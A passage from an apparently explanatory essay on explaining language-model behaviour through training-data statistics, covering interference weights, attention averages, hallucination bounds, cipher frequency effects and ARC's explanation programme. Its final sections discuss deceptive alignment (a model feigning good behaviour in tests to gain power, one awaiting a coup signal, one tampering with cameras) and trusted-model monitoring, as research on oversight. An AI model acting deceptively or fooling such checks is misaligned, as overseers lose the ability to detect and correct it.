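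$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, which for "IN" is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise.

A large weight can have a tiny effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a thousand is "IN". A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of ½ × 9 × 0.001 × 0.00001, or 0.000000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.1 has an effectiveness of ½ × 1 × 0.001 × 0.09, or 0.000045. The second weight is a third the size of the first but a thousand times as effective. In the real model, the "utions" weight is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

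Effectiveness doesn't show whether an effect is good or bad. For that they use helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they remove the weight. Take a weight $w$ from one token to the logit of another. Suppose for simplicity that the model always gives the second token a probability of $p$ after the first, and that it really follows with frequency $q$. Their formula then gives, per occurrence of the first token,

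$$\text{helpfulness}=q\,w+\ln\!\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-w})\big)$$

For "utions" after "IN", $q$ is zero. The logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so the weight is harmful wherever it has any effect. For a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.1, helpfulness is about $q-0.065$. The weight helps if the second token follows the first more than 6.5% of the time and harms if it follows less often. (Without the weight, the model's probability would be about 4% instead of 10%, and at a true rate of 6.5% the two do equally well.)

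The explanation therefore depends on how often the target token actually comes next when the source is active. For "utions", the bigram count is zero. The matrices can explain why a large weight could arise there, since thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions, but they can't show that the weight is interference. In a corpus where people often wrote "INutions", the same weight could be one of the model's most useful. Measuring effectiveness requires only typical inputs, but measuring helpfulness also requires the words that actually followed.

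### How much of the model can go

Large weights are sometimes informative. One feature in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the logits of pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. Another responds to the ends of words in French and similar languages, but its largest weights are to Arabic tokens. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

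A third feature, which responds to line breaks in program code, shows that other parameters can also change what a weight does, as Shlegeris had argued. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the attention heads supply almost the opposite amount. The sum therefore hardly varies from one position to the next, although the weights alone suggest that the feature keeps track of position. The weights that matter most are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stop the feature from responding there.

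Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Most of the expanded model is therefore nearly irrelevant on text of this kind, and removing the least effective weights works far better than removing the smallest ones. Nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful. In each family of weights, the best ones are at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Among weights of middling effectiveness, helpful and harmful ones are mixed.

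The result is less encouraging as a way to make the model readable. Even after losing 85% of its virtual weights, the model has 17 times as many numbers as the original had parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, so a perfect filter that kept every helpful weight would still leave over 150 million. If the effects of removing many weights added up, which they probably don't, keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness.

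Turner and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the choice of parts. The model may, for example, sort tokens by language or part of speech, and a description in those terms might need far fewer connections. They have not found such a description, and it would not remove softmax competition, which causes the four-string problem. Computing helpfulness for every weight also takes a lot of computation, even in this tiny model. Some researchers decompose the weights directly, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether this separates intended connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

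Others train networks that are sparse from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which the vast majority of weights are zero and finds compact circuits for individual tasks. Isolating a circuit still depends on the training data, because the researchers fix every component outside the circuit at its average value over the training text.

A weight that has no effect on ordinary text may still affect unusual text, a problem that worried Olah. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think researchers can quite likely ignore interference when studying alignment, but they are not fully convinced. If researchers can't ignore it, a filter that uses training text would remove some of the connections that matter most for safety.

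### Averaging attention over a corpus

Interference weights show that text is needed to judge single connections. It can also summarise what whole attention heads do. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, run a trained model over a corpus and record how much attention each head pays, on average, from one word to another. For a current token $s$ and an earlier token $t$, the corpus mean field is

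$$P_{st}=\mathbb{E}_s[A_{st}]$$

where $A_{st}$ is the total attention from $s$ to all occurrences of $t$ in one context, and the average runs over all contexts that end in $s$. If $t$ occurs at most once in each context, this splits into two factors:

$$P_{st}=W_{st}\times \Pr\nolimits_s(t)$$

$W_{st}$ is the average attention when $t$ is present, and $\Pr_s(t)$ is the share of contexts in which it is present.

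In the four-sentence corpus, "smile" ends two sentences, and "child" appears in one of them. Suppose a head at "smile" puts 40% of its attention on "child" whenever that word is present. The mean field is then 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.2. A different model might put only 10% of its attention there, which would give 0.05 on the same sentences. The original model might have a mean field of 0.4 on a corpus where "child" appeared in every sentence ending in "smile". Adler and colleagues stress that the mean field is a statistic of the trained model's behaviour on a corpus. Computing it therefore requires both the trained model and text.

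A calculation based on the mean fields predicts how the model's internal representation of a word changes from layer to layer, averaged over all the contexts in which the word occurs. It starts with the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens. At each layer, it combines the words' average representations according to the mean field, adds the result, and applies the layer's MLP once to the average. The output becomes the input for the next layer. Once the mean fields are known, the calculation doesn't run the model on any text or correct its predictions against the true values.

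Adler and colleagues did this for the 1,000 most frequent tokens in each of several models, using averages over 1.5 to 2 million tokens of web text. They scored the predictions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For comparison, they replaced the measured attention with counts of how often words appear within five words of each other. They also tried leaving out the other words, and giving each word the attention pattern of a random other word.

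| Source of the attention pattern | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus mean field | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| No other words | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Another word's pattern | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |

Much of the accuracy comes from the weights and the word itself, since predictions that ignore all other words reach 0.797 for GPT-2. Co-occurrence closes about a third of the gap between that score and the mean field's, and about a quarter of the equivalent gap for Gemma-2. The rest of the gap depends on what the particular model attends to. The co-occurrence version also depends partly on the model, because it uses the measured share of attention that goes to the 1,000 words as a group. Qwen's low co-occurrence score is partly an artifact of a few extreme dimensions. When Adler and colleagues held these at their average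 values, the score rose to 0.498, compared with 0.826 for the mean field.

The choice of corpus matters, but less than one might expect. Predictions for GPT-2 on modern web text scored 0.910 with attention averages from the same kind of text, 0.900 with averages from a different collection of web pages, and 0.826 with averages from books published before 1919. Predictions using no other words scored 0.799.

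### When the average is the whole story, and when it fails

Early in training, the average behaviour of attention heads accounts for nearly everything that attention contributes. Adler and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most frequent (about 65% of positions), they replaced the output of every head with a prediction from its average behaviour, adjusted for the words in each context but not for their order.

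Up to about training step 100, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The models were learning fast, and their loss had already fallen by more than three nats, but this learning took place outside the attention heads. The heads still divided their attention almost as randomly initialised heads do, with each word getting attention roughly in proportion to how often it occurred. The result fits the proof by Im and colleagues that early weights stay close to combinations of corpus statistics, and it also shows that the model's behaviour can be equally simple.

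The match ended soon after step 128, at the same point in all three models. The loss with averaged attention then levelled off while the real loss kept falling. After tens of billions of tokens, the gap was about 2.5 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.8 for the largest. OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and different training data, reached a similar gap. Adler and colleagues suggest that corpus statistics limit how well averaged attention can do in any model. That is plausible, but three models are a small sample, and all three sets of averages came from the same web corpus.

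Some failures of the layer-by-layer predictions have little to do with attention. The predictions apply the MLP once to an average instead of applying it to each occurrence and then averaging, and this shortcut causes most of the error at each layer. The error is usually small, but in Llama-3.2-3B one MLP near the start of the network multiplies the accumulated error by 17, and the average score for the whole network drops to 0.499. The attention averages are as accurate in this model as in others. About 25 of the MLP's 8,192 units cause nearly all of the problem, and Adler and colleagues don't know why this model is so sensitive.

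Averages fail in a more basic way when the answer depends on the particular prompt. If a prompt starts to repeat a random sequence of tokens, GPT-2 can continue the repetition by finding the earlier copy. Replacing its attention with averages raised the loss on such prompts by 9.19 nats, compared with 2.36 on ordinary web text. The task uses two kinds of attention head, and averages describe only one of them well. Some heads always attend to the previous token, so their average behaviour follows from which words tend to be neighbours. Induction heads use the output of those heads to find the earlier copy and the token that came next. Averages over other texts cannot supply that token, because the random sequence appears only in the prompt.

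## Taking data statistics as given, and how much they account for

The simplest way to handle a training-data statistic is to use it openly as a premise. The explanation is then conditional: if a statistic $S$ and a fact $M$ about the model or its training hold, behaviour $B$ follows. In the two imagined worlds, for example, $S$ is the rate at which "Obama" follows "Barack", $M$ is the model's probability of 0.95, and $B$ is its average loss at that point. Anyone can check the calculation of $B$ from $S$ and $M$ without knowing whether $S$ is true.

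Hempel's account of explanation has the same structure. The astronomer in the Mars example could derive the planet's present position from its position last year instead of looking it up, but would then have to look up last year's position. Every derivation of this kind starts from some condition it doesn't derive, so an explanation of a language model isn't defective merely because it takes a statistic as given.

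The comparison is loose in one respect, because Hempel required a law of nature among the premises, and the weights of one particular network are not one. In explanations of language models, the general premise usually comes from mathematics, for example from the proof that average surprise is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares.

### True premises that don't matter

A standard objection to Hempel's account is that premises can imply an outcome without being relevant to it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that he won't. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are irrelevant to the outcome.

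The same thing can happen with training data. Suppose "17 × 24 = 408" occurs fifty times in a training corpus, and the model correctly completes every multiplication that occurs at least fifty times. It follows that the model will answer 408. But if the model has a general method for multiplying two-digit numbers, it would give the same answer without those fifty lines. The deduction looks the same in both cases, so to find out whether the lines matter, someone has to remove them and retrain the model, or find the general method in the weights.

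### From facts that occur once to a minimum error rate

One of the clearest uses of the conditional form concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a minimum rate for these errors from a statistic of the training text and a fact about training. Their result applies to base models, which have not yet been trained further as assistants.

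Their main example is birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. The training data can be treated as $N$ pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer. A question is a singleton if it occurs with an answer exactly once ("I don't know" doesn't count), and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by $N$. If four out of ten pairs give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three give the birthdays of three different people, the singleton rate is 3/10. This differs from the share of people whose birthday appears only once, which is 3/5.

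The singleton rate also estimates how much the data has missed. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If we set aside one of the ten pairs at random, the other nine will lack that person only if the pair was a singleton, which happens three times in ten. The chance that the next birthday question is about someone absent from the data is therefore also about 30%. The singletons are in the data, and a model may have learned all of them perfectly, but their number indicates how many people are missing.

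Kalai and colleagues link missing people to errors by treating the model as a classifier that sorts answers into valid and invalid. Half of the answers it sorts are true ones from the training distribution, and half are random wrong dates. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. Suppose 20% of questions are about missing people, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of them. Every date then falls just below the threshold, and the classifier rejects all the true answers about those people. Those true answers make up 20% of the true half, or 10% of all the answers. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's rate of false answers is at least about twice its rate of misclassification, which gives a minimum of about 20% here.

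The full result for arbitrary facts is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$E\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where $E$ is the share of the model's answers that are false, $s$ is the singleton rate, $K$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Take a training set of 100 million pairs, of which 20 million are singletons. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If $\delta$ is zero, at least 18% of the model's answers to birthday questions must be false. With only 10,000 pairs, the third term would be 0.90 and the theorem would allow any error rate. The bound is nearly as high as it could be, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would give false answers at most 20.1% of the time on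 the larger set.

### What calibration does in the argument

The quantity $\delta$ compares two shares. One is how often the model itself produces an answer that it rates above the threshold, and the other is how often an answer from the training distribution lies above it. The table shows three imaginary models that are right about everyone in the data. In each case, 20% of questions are about missing people and the training distribution always supplies an answer. (The lower bound leaves out the term that depends on $N$.)

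| Response to questions about missing people | $\delta$ | False answers | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over 365 dates | 0 | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0% | None |
| Gives one date all the probability | 0.20 | 19.9% | None |

The model that answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated because it gives a high probability to a response that never appears in the training text. The model that picks one date is equally miscalibrated and still makes errors. A model therefore has to be miscalibrated to avoid false answers about people missing from the training text, but a miscalibrated model can still give false answers.

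Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were not zero, multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would lower the loss. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn it in training. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument, since the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

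### Replies to the singleton argument

Some researchers had argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Their theorem applies to such a program but does not imply that it makes errors, because its $\delta$ is large.

This also limits what the theorem can explain about chatbots, whose later training may have destroyed their calibration. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames their errors on tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Explaining why a chatbot gives false birthdays therefore requires premises about both the training text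 and how its developers scored it.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that its examples are independent draws, that users ask questions in the same proportions, and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more realistic text, questions and wordings to raise the error rate, so the lower bound would still hold. But the theorem also assumes that facts follow no pattern, and some do. A model can often guess a person's native language from their birthplace, even if the training text never mentions that person. For facts like these, the singleton rate would overestimate the error rate.

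The argument also shows why relevance needs a separate check. Suppose someone copies every document in the corpus once. The singleton rate drops to zero because no fact appears exactly once, but the same people are missing from the corpus and the model has no new information about them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the copies are not independent draws. The errors come from the missing people, and the singleton rate is only evidence of how many there are.

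*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, contained an earlier version of the theorem that did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. Researchers have since tested that version by altering a corpus and retraining models on it. Before discussing such experiments, this section considers how much frequency and co-occurrence can explain about a model's behaviour.

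### Common and uncommon ciphers

Few theorems connect a model's behaviour to a corpus statistic, so researchers usually propose the connection as a hypothesis and look for evidence. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that models trained to predict text would do better on tasks and answers that are common in text, even where frequency should make no difference.

One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13 moves letters 13 places, and rot-2 moves them two. They are equally mechanical to decode, but rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded the rot-13 version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it", but decoded the rot-2 version as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence (51%) than when it was an unlikely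 one (13%).

Later work showed that the effect depends on how the model reaches its answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts, using words from five bands of probability. Its accuracy was zero on most shifts with an ordinary prompt, but averaged 32% when the prompt made it write out the steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason, did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways.

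These results are now mainly of historical interest. In an informal test in April 2026, the programming website Invent with Python (2026) sent several chatbots a rot-13 message. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 decoded it in seven seconds and a DeepSeek model in 21. But rot-13 is the easy case. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) found that even leading models struggled to reason in less well-known ciphers, and that skill with a cipher correlated with how common it was in pretraining data. A model that can write and run a short program does not need to rely on familiarity, because the program works equally well for every shift. Rot-13 would still be more common than other shifts in such a model's training data, but that would no longer help to explain the model's accuracy.

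### Predicting a model's probabilities from counts

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how much of models' behaviour simple statistics account for in ordinary text, whereas the cipher tests concern one unusual task. They trained 18 small models with three architectures and saved each one 73 times during training, giving 1,314 checkpoints. They also used existing models with up to 12 billion parameters. Every checkpoint assigned probabilities to about 78,000 words in web sentences that were not in the models' training data.

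Michaelov and colleagues then tried to reproduce the logarithms of these probabilities with a weighted sum of the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the four words before it, with shorter sequences as a fallback. They measured similarity with a separate set of word representations.

The quality of such a fit is usually given as a share of variance. It is 100% if the formula reproduces every difference between words, and 0% if it does no better than guessing the average each time. Early in training, when word frequency had its strongest effect, the formula accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share fell after that peak, most in the largest models, but apart from the first steps of training (at most 128), it never dropped below half. In all the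 architectures, frequency became important first, and then 5-gram probability took over much of its role.

Half of the variance is a lot for three numbers to account for. But the largest models moved furthest from the formula, and they were already doing better on standard benchmarks in the same phase. The behaviour that the formula doesn't reproduce may therefore include much of what makes these models useful.

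The fit also doesn't show that the counts caused the predictions, because any good predictor of English will give common sequences a high probability, however it works. Michaelov and colleagues got nearly the same fit with counts from a corpus other than the model's own training data, which suggests that the formula captures general facts about English more than facts about a particular corpus. They did find that models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would predict. This could be a lasting effect of word frequency, or word frequency could be making up for errors in the 5-gram counts, which are sparse.

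### When co-occurrence stops explaining the differences

Word counts did much worse in a study of how a model learns to translate. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on text in nine languages, with no deliberately added translations, and saved it 200 times. They tested it on 100 concepts in all 72 combinations of source and target language, and recorded when it first translated each word pair correctly. They tried to predict that time from how many times each word had occurred so far and how many times the two had occurred within 150 characters of each other.

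The three counts together accounted for only 8.7% of the variance. Source-word frequency contributed 45% of that share, co-occurrence 37% and target-word frequency 18%. Körner and colleagues concluded that simple corpus frequencies do not strongly predict when the model learns a translation.

That conclusion may be too strong, because they counted occurrences only up to the first correct translation. Suppose the model learned every pair after exactly 1,000 joint occurrences. It would learn a pair that occurred together at every training step by step 1,000, and one that did so at every tenth step by step 10,000. Frequency would completely determine when the model learned each pair, but both counts would be 1,000, so the counts would account for none of the variance in timing. The rate of occurrence over the whole corpus would be a better test. The first success is also a noisy measure. The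 model translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at some point, but its accuracy at the end of training was only 32.1%.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, followed the role of co-occurrence over time. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening in the room. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn from the text that the "book" in a note and the "book" in speech go together. To test this for 100 common nouns, they gave the model a note such as "asked for a new book", followed by the spoken words "I love this". They measured how much less surprising the spoken word "book" was after this than when the note was about something else, such as a toy.

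In transformers, the benefit of the matching note grew throughout training. Wu and colleagues also counted how many 512-token stretches contained both versions of each noun. The share of variance that these counts accounted for rose sharply early in training, then fell while the benefit kept growing. (The corpus mean field of Adler and colleagues also fitted early training well and later fell behind.) In LSTMs, an older type of network, the share kept rising but the matching note hardly helped.

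Wu and colleagues infer that the transformers came to rely on something richer than co-occurrence. Their results support this for the differences between nouns. But co-occurrence may still have been necessary for learning the connection between a noun's two tokens, since the two tokens for "book" have no other link. Once all 100 nouns have occurred with their counterparts often enough, further differences in the counts may not matter.

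After 20,000 training steps, switching off the attention heads that carry information from the note to the spoken word raised the average surprise from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 4.76. This is causal evidence about a mechanism inside the model, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a different corpus.

### Frequency as a fallback

A study of English modal verbs suggests one reason frequency explains some behaviour well and other behaviour badly. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is obliged to be there or that the speaker has concluded that he is. "May" can express either permission or possibility. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested whether models represent these meanings differently. For each meaning of a verb, they averaged a model's internal representations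 of the verb in sentences where it had that meaning. They then checked which average was closer to the verb's representation in a new sentence.

In written American English, "may" expresses possibility 83% of the time, and "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time. GPT-2's accuracy followed this pattern when the sentences came without context, but the pattern disappeared when an earlier sentence made the meaning clear:

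| Verb and meaning | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with a clarifying sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "may", possibility | 99% | 95% |
| "may", permission | 26% | 97% |
| "must", obligation | 99% | 97% |
| "must", conclusion | 8% | 97% |

GPT-2 therefore seems to default to the common meaning when the text doesn't show which meaning is intended. But the two columns use different sentences, and the pattern has exceptions. On a small set of sentences from speech to children, again without context, GPT-2 did better on the less common meaning of "may". RoBERTa, which also uses the words after the verb, scored at least 87% on every meaning in the first set.

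The statistic is also partly an assumption. Başar and colleagues took the percentages from studies of other corpora, because labelling every "may" and "must" in the models' own training data would have been far too much work. If the proportions in the training data were different, the conditional explanation would have a false premise.

### Changing the corpus and training again

The most direct way to test whether a statistic matters is to change it and train another model, for instance by deleting every sentence that mentions two months of the year. Developers sometimes change the data partway through training, which provides a rough natural experiment.

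*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures which year a model implicitly treats as the present. After "In 1960 there", the more probable verb should be "was", and after the same phrase with a future year, it should be "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones. In 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

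The training data for the OLMo2 family of models is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the implied year with the text. OLMo2's developers trained the models first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, curated one. The table shows the implied year after each stage, and the year obtained by applying the same rule to simple counts of the text.

| Source of the implied year | First stage | Second stage |
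|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" and a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

When the year in the text moved forward, the models' implied year did too. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation at a single point in time, but the two corpora differed in many ways besides their dates.

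In a more controlled test, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model themselves. When they asked directly for the current year, a control version answered 2023 with an average confidence of 47.5%, while a version fine-tuned on data without years answered 2021 with a confidence of 19%. The implied year was much harder to change, and reached the target in only one of the eight models they fine-tuned on text with shifted years. A premise about how often years appear in training text therefore has to specify the stage of training and the behaviour to be explained.

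Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton argument by making training sets in which they controlled how often each fact was repeated. Their simplest models were bigram models, which they trained from scratch on 10,000 statements about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Errors could rise more slowly than the singleton rate without contradicting the theorem because miscalibration rose too.

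The effect had the same direction in four existing transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons produced fewer falsehoods and learned faster. However, all the training sets were the same size, so those with fewer singletons also contained fewer different facts and repeated each one more often. The experiment shows that the pattern of repetition affects errors, but it can't separate the effect of singletons from the effects of these other changes.

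Miao and Kearns also tested the calibration part of the theorem. They fine-tuned T5-small, a Google model, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. This made the model less calibrated and reduced its rate of false statements by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. They suggest that repetition makes the model concentrate on facts it has learned well, and warn that it could also make the model bring up the repeated facts too often.

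The result depended on the architecture. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples at the end of training increased the rate of false statements, but repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. In the T5 models, early repetition made no difference to the final rate. Someone who knew only which examples were repeated, and how often, could not have predicted even the direction of the effect.

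## Deciding which facts may be taken as given

A conditional explanation can use any true statement as its premise, but some true statements leave nothing to explain. Suppose a chatbot has refused to help with a burglary in every test, and someone explains this with the premise "the chatbot refuses to help with burglaries". This premise is useless, even though it is true as far as anyone knows, the behaviour follows from it, and it is not irrelevant in the way that Salmon's birth control pills are. It is hard to state a rule that excludes this premise but allows "'Obama' usually follows 'Barack'", which seems more acceptable.

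### Matolcsi's dilemma

David Matolcsi did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. After leaving, Matolcsi described this problem as the biggest of several worries about ARC's plans, and gave the most ambitious of those plans roughly a 0% chance of working. ARC recommends the critique to readers who want to understand the objections to its research.

The plans rest on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. It holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation which, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the fact itself. A trained network is a mathematical object, so ARC hoped to find an explanation for anything a network does. Matolcsi argued that this can't be quite right:

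1. Some regularities have no explanation inside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 can't trace "Barack Obama" back through American politics to the Big Bang, so it has to accept the pair as a brute fact about the training text.
2. "The model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" is also a regularity that people observe in tests, and it also has its roots in the training data.
3. An explanation that accepts this as brute too is empty, and does nothing for safety.
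4. Researchers therefore need a line between the regularities they may accept and those they must explain.
5. Nobody knows where that line is.

("Brute" here means only that the network contains no explanation.)

The third step matters because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing only because this serves some other aim. An honest model and a deceptive one could give identical answers in every test, so an explanation built on the premise "it behaves nicely when asked" can't help anyone tell them apart or predict what either would do elsewhere.

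Many premises fall between the two extremes. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by pointing out that the staff are competent and that stacking shelves is their job, without knowing where the food comes from. Explanations of an AI system that deals with people and other AI systems will probably need some premises like these. But Matolcsi also imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, where the premise is that the system is very good at making the cameras show a diamond. The cameras will then show one whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

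The second step of the argument is the most open to challenge. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a fact about what people wrote, whereas the model's niceness is a fact about its output, which the weights determine for every prompt. In 2025 this difference would not have settled the matter, because ARC then expected to take even some facts of pure logic as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Whatever is true about a queen's value follows from the rules of chess, but a network may have learned the figure from many games. If an explanation may use that figure without deriving it, it is unclear why it may not do the same with "the model tells the truth".

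### Spending a limited budget

ARC planned to search for explanations automatically and score their quality, rather than draw a strict line between facts that may be taken as given and facts that need explaining. The search could use compute equal to some percentage of what was used to train the model. It would begin with whatever was easiest and most important to explain, and stop when the compute ran out. ARC hoped that by then it would have explained every part of the behaviour in which deception could hide. Steering the search towards those parts is the problem of capacity allocation.

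The score has to discourage the search from trying to explain the Barack pair, or the search will spend its budget on American history. But it also has to reward the search for breaking "the model behaves nicely in tests" into smaller claims, such as that the model wants power and that seeming harmless in tests is a way to get it, if the model really works that way. Matolcsi knew of no formal language in which a search would easily find that decomposition and still treat the Barack pair as an axiom. A score that rewards deeper explanations too much could also lead the search to use up its budget on theories the model never learned, such as the law of gravity that explains why apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth.

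Matolcsi doubted that anyone could make the obvious remedy precise, which is to explain only what the model itself understands. ARC was studying small networks that pick out the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands. Researchers also can't easily explain a model's thinking while ignoring its picture of the world, because the two may not separate cleanly and the picture can matter. For example, a model waiting for a signal to start a coup is dangerous partly because of its expectations about when the signal might come. Even a model's own thinking may be full of quirks that it can't explain, as human psychology is.

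ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose a slower, trusted model can judge whether any action proposed by an untrusted model would be catastrophic. It is too slow to check every action in practice, but researchers could treat the two models as one system and ask why the trusted model so rarely flags an action. They would then need to explain only the parts of the untrusted model that affect whether an action is flagged. This gives a usable idea of importance, but Matolcsi knew of no plan for tracing the flags back through the trusted model to those parts.

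### Copying what training does

One defender of ARC's plan replied that ordinary training already solves a very similar problem. A network has too few parameters to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately, so it has to learn something more general behind them. But it does have to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss, separates the facts to compress from those to memorise without anyone labelling them. A good score for explanations might do the same if it treated a fact as an axiom only to the extent that training did.

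Deception would then need no special rule. A deceptive model is nice in tests because it has worked out that being nice benefits it, so training did not store its niceness as a separate fact. An explanation that followed the model closely would derive the niceness from that reasoning.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. Training resembles a preference for simple models combined with evidence from data, so it is not very surprising that it divides its capacity sensibly. But a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily get rid of deceptive models. The search for explanations must also reliably explain deception, even when deception doesn't affect the model's performance and explaining it makes nothing simpler, and it must ignore the countless other facts that don't affect performance either. Matolcsi couldn't see what sort of prior, or initial preference among explanations, would do both.

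Training is good at sorting facts by how much they help prediction, but that is no evidence that it would expose a difference that doesn't affect prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100,000 follows "Barack", and that storing the pair lowers the loss on that token by 10 bits. The average loss falls by only 0.0001 bits per token, but this adds up to a billion bits over 10 trillion tokens of training text. An honest and a deceptive model that assign the same probabilities throughout the text have the same total loss, however long the text is.

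The defender could answer that an explanation should follow the model's calculations as well as its output, and that the two models calculate differently. This is a fair answer, but it requires a method for reading those calculations, and the rule "treat as axioms whatever training treats as axioms" doesn't provide one.

### Facts that follow from computation

ARC's position had changed by 2026. A researcher who had recently returned there, apparently Paul Christiano, explained that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and needs empirical regularities only where data come from an unknown input distribution. An explanation of a chess model can therefore no longer take the value of a queen as given. If the model plays an opponent whose program is also known, the two programs and the rules determine how much losing the queen hurts its chances. ARC would like to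 deduce, for example, that the model becomes 96.2% less likely to win, more accurately than someone could estimate by playing out a batch of games.

The same test sorts the other examples:

| Fact | What determines it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| How much a lost queen hurts a chess model against a known program | Rules and both programs | Derive it |
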